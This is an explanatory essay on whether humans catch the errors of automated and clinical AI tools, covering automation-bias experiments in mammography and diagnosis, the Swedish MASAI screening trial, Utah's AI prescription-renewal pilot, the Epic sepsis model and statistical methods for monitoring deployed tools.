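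Ford's system used a camera to follow the driver's gaze, but the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road restarted the timer for its distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering it. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Railways had the same problem much earlier. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly to confirm that he is awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* notes that drivers can come to operate these devices automatically, and keep doing so correctly when they are no longer properly aware of their surroundings. Control-room managers made operators write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

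Another approach is to leave the person part of the task. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other drivers to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Drivers may not do what they say, and a hand on the wheel does not guarantee attention to the road. Still, the finding fits what Bainbridge noticed in industrial plants. Operators who controlled a process by hand spotted abnormal readings on the instruments they were using, but could be as poor as anyone at noticing changes on the others.

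## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of AI diagnostic tools?

A radiologist who sees an AI's reading of an image still reads the image herself, so she should be better placed to notice a mistake than a driver whose car is steering itself. In most experiments where researchers knowingly gave clinicians wrong AI advice, the clinicians followed much of it. Yet in the largest trial of AI in actual breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with the software than without it.

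### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

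| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded most images incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced ones were also the most likely to accept a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary tests.

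The table probably overstates the harm. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, which presumably helped, rather than with no suggestions. They also counted radiologists as wrong if they were off by one grade, even when the difference would hardly have mattered to the patient.

In *Automation bias in action*, a later study, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested how the real mistakes of a commercial AI tool affected ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same ones with it six weeks later. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the tool had missed 14 of those. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on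 mammography*.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56). Such small differences can hardly explain so many missed cancers. Readers seem to have looked at the images in much the same way with the AI but been more willing to call them normal.

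The readers coped better with the tool's false alarms. For 14 healthy women whose images the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity was 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Low scores may have reassured them, since the tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. On one normal image with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and two did so with it. The readers had also seen every image once before, which may have helped.

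The researchers concluded that makers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But lowering a tool's threshold for marking an image would also produce more marks, and readers took about 25 seconds over an image with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against missed disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each level had only three readers, but the difference makes sense. An experienced reader can use her knowledge to check the one spot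 the AI marked, but she has to search the whole scan for disease it missed.

### Explanations of biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch bad AI advice. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

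Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model that was systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of images. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from AuntMinnieEurope, gives the resulting levels of accuracy:

| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
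|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no advice. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, but that gain could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible.

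According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have discounted the prediction, as the dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's example did. But two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients, so they may not have recognised the bias in the explanations.

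### Chatbot advice and AI training

If clinicians miss AI's mistakes partly because they don't know how it fails, training might help. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, the physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had put serious errors for three of the six cases.

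Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The partly wrong advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on average in the cases where they occurred.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, points out that the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because every physician in it had taken the AI course. The training may therefore have helped, but physicians were still prone to error after 20 hours of it.

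Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that the trial shows how bad information affects physicians in general and nothing specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports this. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Qazi and colleagues also did not include a group that got the same errors from a textbook or a colleague.

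So "automation bias" may be a misleading name for what happened. But a hospital that counts on its physicians to catch a chatbot's mistakes still needs them to recognise bad information, whatever its source, and the physicians in this trial often didn't. A chatbot's errors can also spread further than a colleague's, because thousands of physicians may consult the same model and get the same wrong answer.

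Physicians need help telling good AI advice from bad, so simply relying on AI less is not the remedy. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

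Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this second trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy on each case. The researchers averaged the judgements of three AI models from different families to produce the rating.

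The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The case-by-case rating probably had the larger effect, because a benchmark score applies equally to all six cases and physicians cannot use it to identify which three to doubt.

The method may work less well on errors that a model makes itself. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made, and other models may easily detect these. When a model gets a hard case wrong, other models may well make the same mistake, and the physician would then see a green light next to a wrong answer.

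### Correct grades and wrong treatment

Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice even after reaching the right answer themselves. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of images from 15 invented breast cases, without the images themselves. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. The residents gave each case a BI-RADS grade and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months.

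When the AI's estimates were wrong, the residents graded 93 of 150 cases correctly. But in about 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they chose the management that fitted the AI's estimate instead of their own grade. Their median confidence in the estimate was 2 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4 when it was right, so they did not simply believe the AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe these choices as delegating responsibility. Some may also have reflected caution, since a resident who thinks a lump is harmless may still order a biopsy if the AI estimates a high risk of cancer. But caution can't explain cases where a resident does too little because the estimate is low.

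Wrong estimates affected junior residents much more than senior ones. Junior residents' share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% with right estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones, and for cancers it fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%). The senior residents' results are more encouraging than those of experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiments. But someone else had already looked at the image and described the findings in words, so the residents didn't have to do the hardest part of the job.

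### The Swedish mammography trial

Experiments with planted errors are designed to show how clinicians go wrong. To learn whether AI helps or harms patients overall, researchers have to test it in ordinary care. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with nearly 106,000 women who attended routine screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

The trial randomly assigned half of the women to the standard European procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination. For the other half, AI software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious regions, but the radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the image themselves.

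They could see the score from the start, and this was deliberate. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected a radiologist who knew that an image had a low score to raise fewer false alarms, and one who knew that it had a high score to miss fewer cancers. Their figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how well the software had sorted them:

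| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found | Women screened for each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist reading images scored 1 to 7 would find about one cancer every 100 hours.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal (772 and 765), and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

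The software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists often overrode it. They had instructions to recall all of these women except in cases of obvious false alarm, but recalled only 38.9%.

Detecting more cancers at screening is reassuring only if interval cancers, those that surface between two screenings, do not increase. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or about 82 women against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI would avoid increasing interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results showed that it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

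The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Most of the extra ones would probably not have surfaced within the two years, and some might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the low-grade early growths that most worry critics of screening. Nobody yet knows whether finding these cancers sooner saves lives.

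The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* notes. Two other prospective studies also had favorable results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in Korea, where one person reads each mammogram, found 13.8% more cancers with AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was at least as good as with both radiologists.

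### How a team can improve while missing the tool's errors

Clinicians can get better results overall with an AI tool and still often fail to catch its mistakes. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 70 of every 100 cancers. She then gets a tool that flags 80 of the 100. She finds 85% of the flagged cancers (68) but only 40% of the other 20 (8), so her total rises to 76. But if she used to find 70% of the 20 unflagged cancers (14), she now misses six that she would have found without the tool.

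In general, if the tool fails to flag a share *m* of cancers, and she finds a share *a* of those it flags and *b* of those it doesn't, she finds

(1 − *m*) × *a* + *m* × *b*.

With the numbers above, she does better with the tool if it misses fewer than a third of cancers. In the NHS experiment, the researchers chose images so that the tool missed 14 of 40, or 35%.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once with AI and once without. Between them they had 312 chances to recognise an invasive cancer. They missed about 54 without the AI and 35 with it. But five of the 35 were cancers that the pathologists had recognised unaided and then missed when the AI's prediction was wrong. Whenever the AI and a pathologist both missed a cancer, the screen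 had shown a low confidence score next to the prediction. The less experienced pathologists seem to have ignored it.

Eye-tracking suggests how an AI tool can both help and hinder radiologists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. They were more accurate with it, and AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on the regions it marked and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the marks are correct, but it leaves less time to find a cancer the tool didn't mark.

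The Swedish procedure partly guards against this, since radiologists looked at each image before they saw any marks. But it assigned the second radiologist to images the software had rated suspicious. If the software gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist looked at the image, and she knew the score was low. The interval cancers show that this did not make screening worse overall, but not how often the single radiologist caught what the software had missed.

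### Do doctors lose skill?

Bainbridge's worry about fading skills applies to doctors who work with AI every day. The main clinical evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the procedure. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

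Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced the software. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

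Sánchez regards this only as an early warning. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres during those months. Doctors may also have used the software for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, in which case they would have found fewer in the rest even if their skill had not declined. Three months is too short to show whether a decline lasts.

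Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to the software marking the screen may search less actively without it, and might recover within days of being reminded. A real loss of skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without the software and testing them repeatedly after it is withdrawn.

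How much this matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. The drop of six points is smaller than the gain of 14 in the trial with AI, so patients might still be better off in a hospital where the software is always on. Patients would be worse off if their doctor moved to a clinic without it, or if they came in when it was broken. The drop also weakens human oversight, since a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is less able to notice the ones the software misses.

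### What experiments with planted errors cannot show

Errors planted in studies are far more common than the errors a good tool makes. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and in both chatbot trials half of the cases contained errors. In the first part of the Swedish trial, radiologists found 36 cancers among the 36,815 women with scores below 10, or about one in 1,000. The software also missed cancers that the radiologists missed, but a radiologist would still read hundreds of images between the software's errors.

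These experiments can't show how many patients AI advice harms. Jabbour and colleagues found that ordinary predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, AI advice would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about one patient in five got a biased prediction. But that average could hide a serious injustice. If a model is biased about patients over 80, they get bad advice every time while younger patients benefit.

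The experiments also can't show what share of real errors clinicians catch, and they could overestimate or underestimate it. Participants who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have many chances to become suspicious. Errors are rarer in a clinic, and research on supervising automation suggests that people may be even less likely to notice them there. Lång and colleagues warned that good trial results could lead to over-reliance on AI over time. But participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and they might take more care in a clinic.

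Real errors also differ in kind from planted ones. A researcher can attach a wrong grade to an easy image, whereas a good tool mostly fails on images that people also find difficult. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the version of Transpara used in Sweden gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Some of those interval cancers were not visible at the time. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had low AI scores. Radiologists who reread the screening images, knowing that cancer had followed, still judged 12 of the 19 to be normal, so greater vigilance would not have caught those 12.

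The Swedish researchers are now collecting some of the missing evidence. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that they are running the same software on the standard group's mammograms, which radiologists had read without AI. They can compare how well radiologists read low-scoring images with and without knowing the score. The comparison won't isolate the effect of the score, because low-scoring images had two readers in the standard group and only one in the AI group. The researchers are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier images.

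## How much monitoring justifies an end to case-by-case review?

A hospital that reviews every output of an AI tool builds a record of how often the tool is wrong. If the reviewers find few or no errors, the hospital will want to know when they can stop reviewing every output.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the tool's true error rate is p and each case is independent of the others. The chance that n cases in a row contain no error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so the hospital can find the highest rate that still fits its record by setting this chance to 5%:

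(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tool with an error rate above 3/n would produce such a clean run less than one time in 20, so in that sense the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is lower.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below (reviewers catch every error) | Error rate is below (reviewers catch half) |
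|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If reviewers catch only a share q of the errors, they see errors at a rate of p × q, and the bound rises to 3/(n × q). The NHS readers who used AI found only 39% of the cancers their tool missed. Reviewers like them could check 250 cases, find nothing wrong, and still be using a tool that errs in 3% of cases.

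Finding an error also raises the bound. If reviewers make no mistakes, one error in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.9%, and two errors with a rate of up to 2.5%. All these figures assume that future cases resemble the ones checked and that nobody changes the tool.

### When reviewing a case is worth its cost

A hospital can have good reason to stop reviewing every case even if its AI tool still makes mistakes. Reviews are worth their cost only while p × q × h is greater than c, where p is the tool's error rate, q is the share of errors that reviewers catch, h is the harm from an error and c is the cost of a review. Suppose the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, an error does $10,000 of harm and a review costs $20. Reviewers who catch half of the errors prevent an average of $50 of harm per case, which is more than the review costs. If they catch only a fifth, they prevent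 $20 per case and the hospital breaks even.

By this test, review is no longer worthwhile once p is below c/(q × h). By the rule of three, a clean record of n cases shows that p is below 3/(n × q). The hospital therefore needs 3h/c clean cases, or 1,500 in this example. The catch rate q cancels out because careless reviewers produce a weaker record but also give the hospital less reason to continue reviews.

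If a hospital's reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, finding none in 1,500 cases is still compatible with an error rate of 1%, or $100 of expected harm per case. The hospital may reasonably end the reviews because they achieve little, but it has no grounds for calling the tool safe, and it needs better reviewers or a different tool.

The cost test also leaves out the value of the record, which grows with every reviewed case. The hospital can keep some of that value by reviewing a random sample, but it will then be slower to notice a change in the tool's error rate. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases a month and its error rate rises to 2%. If staff review 10% of the cases and catch half of the errors in them, they will notice, on average, one of the month's 20 errors, and there is a 37% chance that they will notice none.

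### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a public attempt to move from full review to sampling. A patient who wants a renewal photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that both sides signed in October 2025. It sets out three phases:

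1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that, under this plan, physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed contract bases the count on patients, with no separate count for each class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

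The contract also contradicts Fierce Healthcare on the 10% checks, since sampling begins only in the third phase.

The new threshold is much stricter. If 5% of requests were for blood thinners, the first 250 cases would include about 12 of them, and 12 clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. With 250 clean blood thinner cases, that upper limit falls to 1.2%.

The original contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. In a sister pilot with Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. The 98% threshold allows at most four disagreements. If all four were real errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

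### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter carrying 11 names, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

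The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician still reviewed every renewal in phase one. That is a fair reply about phase one, but the board also worried about what the pilot was meant to lead to.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* They are on the list of about 190 drugs, and they become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the software ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, and that patients see a physician after about 90 days. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from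 the list, and the state has since done so.

### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

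The 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If each physician had independently doubted a random 9% of renewals, at least one of them would have approved more than 99%. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that both physicians tended to doubt the same renewals. Some of those renewals may have been mistakes.

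Agreement also doesn't show that a renewal was right, because the physicians judged it from the information the AI had gathered. The state's May memorandum lists what a pharmacy record can leave out, including recent laboratory values, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. If a patient has developed kidney disease since her last prescription and doesn't mention it, the AI and both physicians may approve a drug she should no longer take.

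*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good news about the AI's judgement on ordinary cases. But if physicians disagree with one another about one renewal in ten, counting disagreements won't show whether the AI makes a serious mistake in one case in 100 or one in 1,000.

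The seriousness of each disagreement is more informative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported after about three months that the company, Doctronic, had itself rated the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, had criticised the absence of any plan for an independent evaluation, which the state has since commissioned.

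Physicians thought that 31% of the cases the AI escalated did not need a physician. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of them. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the system would also start making decisions in cases where physicians have not yet seen it do so.

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch in January. Its 12-month term ran to October 2026. Late that month, the state's FAQ described any continuation as a decision for the office and announced no move to phase two. Meanwhile, Utah is expanding the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions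 in Utah*, reports that Legion still planned to start its pilot before the end of the year.

### What performance monitoring needs

To monitor performance once case-by-case review ends, the hospital has to record each output and the software version that produced it, decide in advance what error rate would make it act, and later find out what the correct output was, which is usually the hardest part.

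Outcomes may become known late, as they do for missed cancers, or not at all. Women with suspicious mammograms have biopsies, so the hospital soon learns about false alarms, but women with normal results go home without one. To look for missed cancers sooner, the hospital can have radiologists reread a random sample of the images that were passed as normal. If one in 1,000 of these images shows a cancer, a radiologist who rereads 500 a month will see one with a cancer every two months on average.

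A good tool can look less accurate when doctors act on its alerts, and the more cases they prevent, the worse it looks. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop sepsis unless they are treated early. A tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent half of those 80 cases. The hospital's records then show 60 cases of sepsis, of which the tool flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67% when it is actually 80%, and the share of its alerts that were correct appears to be 20% when it is actually 40%.

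The same effect can spoil a model that its makers refit on recent data, because the model may learn that patients with the warning signs of sepsis usually turn out fine. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). A hospital could avoid it by withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, but those patients would miss a warning that might save them. It can more easily record which patients were treated because of an alert and analyse them separately.

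After a software update, the record of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. But the hospital can run both versions on stored cases and have staff review only those where the outputs differ. If the versions differ on 0.5% of 10,000 stored cases, staff would review 50. This shows what the update changed, but not the mistakes that both versions make.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, is the best-known example of a tool that hospitals used widely before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which calculated a risk score from a patient's record every few minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

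Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays with a separate definition of sepsis based on each patient's record, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It flagged only 183 of the patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

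Any hospital with enough patients and a few analysts could have run this test on its own records without knowing how Epic had trained the model. But the training helps to explain the result. Epic's original model used data on what clinicians had already ordered, including antibiotics, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later study from Michigan, counted only the scores from before clinicians seemed to have recognised the illness, and found that the model did about as well as guessing.

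The same model can have an average AUC of 0.87 or 0.63, depending on which scores the researchers include. A hospital monitoring a warning system has to count only the warnings that come early enough to be useful.

The model also shows how quickly a distribution shift can affect a tool. Wong and colleagues found that in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the daily number of alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker, and many had a new disease with some of the same signs as sepsis. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off.

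Epic disputed the first study's methods. In 2022 it released a revised model, with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Detecting drift

The rise in sepsis alerts was visible long before anyone knew which patients had sepsis. Many monitoring systems look for changes like this by comparing recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period, and they raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit.

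Suppose screening software reads 1,000 mammograms a week and normally flags 5% of them, or about 50. Chance alone will typically move the weekly count up or down by about seven. If the hospital sets its limits at three times that distance, it investigates when the count falls below 30 or rises above 70. A jump to 8% would probably trigger an alarm in the first week. A jump to 6% would take about three months on average to trigger one, because most weekly counts would stay within the limits. The hospital can detect such a change sooner by adding up small deviations from week to week.

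Tighter limits would also help, but they would cause more false alarms. Even with limits this wide, a hospital that tracks ten measures a week for each of 50 tools would get more than one false alarm a week, although any single measure gives one only about once in seven years. Staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the tool may not be making more mistakes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) found that the measured performance of a chest X-ray model hardly changed when patients with COVID-19 began to arrive, while a direct comparison of the images detected the change. A tool can also get worse without setting off an alarm. For example, software that starts to miss one type of cancer while flagging more healthy women could still flag the same total number of women. Hospitals therefore need to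 monitor both the images and the tool's performance.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*. They used the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted which patients would die within two weeks. Their monitor compared new patients' data with older data without waiting for the outcomes. It detected harmful shifts between types of hospital and during the pandemic, and refitting the model after an alarm improved its predictions during the pandemic. Because the test used past records, it doesn't show how hospital staff would have handled the alarms.

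Stanford Health Care describes the system it uses in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025). Its staff separately monitor whether the software is running properly, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether it still benefits anyone. For each tool, they decide beforehand who will review the figures and what they will do if the results are bad. Utah has adopted a similar idea for its newer pilots. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

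Stanford is unusually well equipped to evaluate its models. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The figures were higher in a 2024 federal survey, where about four in five such hospitals reported some evaluation after a model went into use. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could have answered yes after a single check in the first year.

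### Failures too rare to count

Monitoring works for errors that happen often enough to measure. Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million decisions would be too many, and there may never be a record long enough to show that the rate is lower than that.

Regulators expect the chance of aircraft software failing in a way that would destroy the aircraft to be less than about one in a billion per hour of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers whether testing could establish this. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. With 10,000 computers running day and night, it would still take 34 years, and any change to the software could mean starting again.

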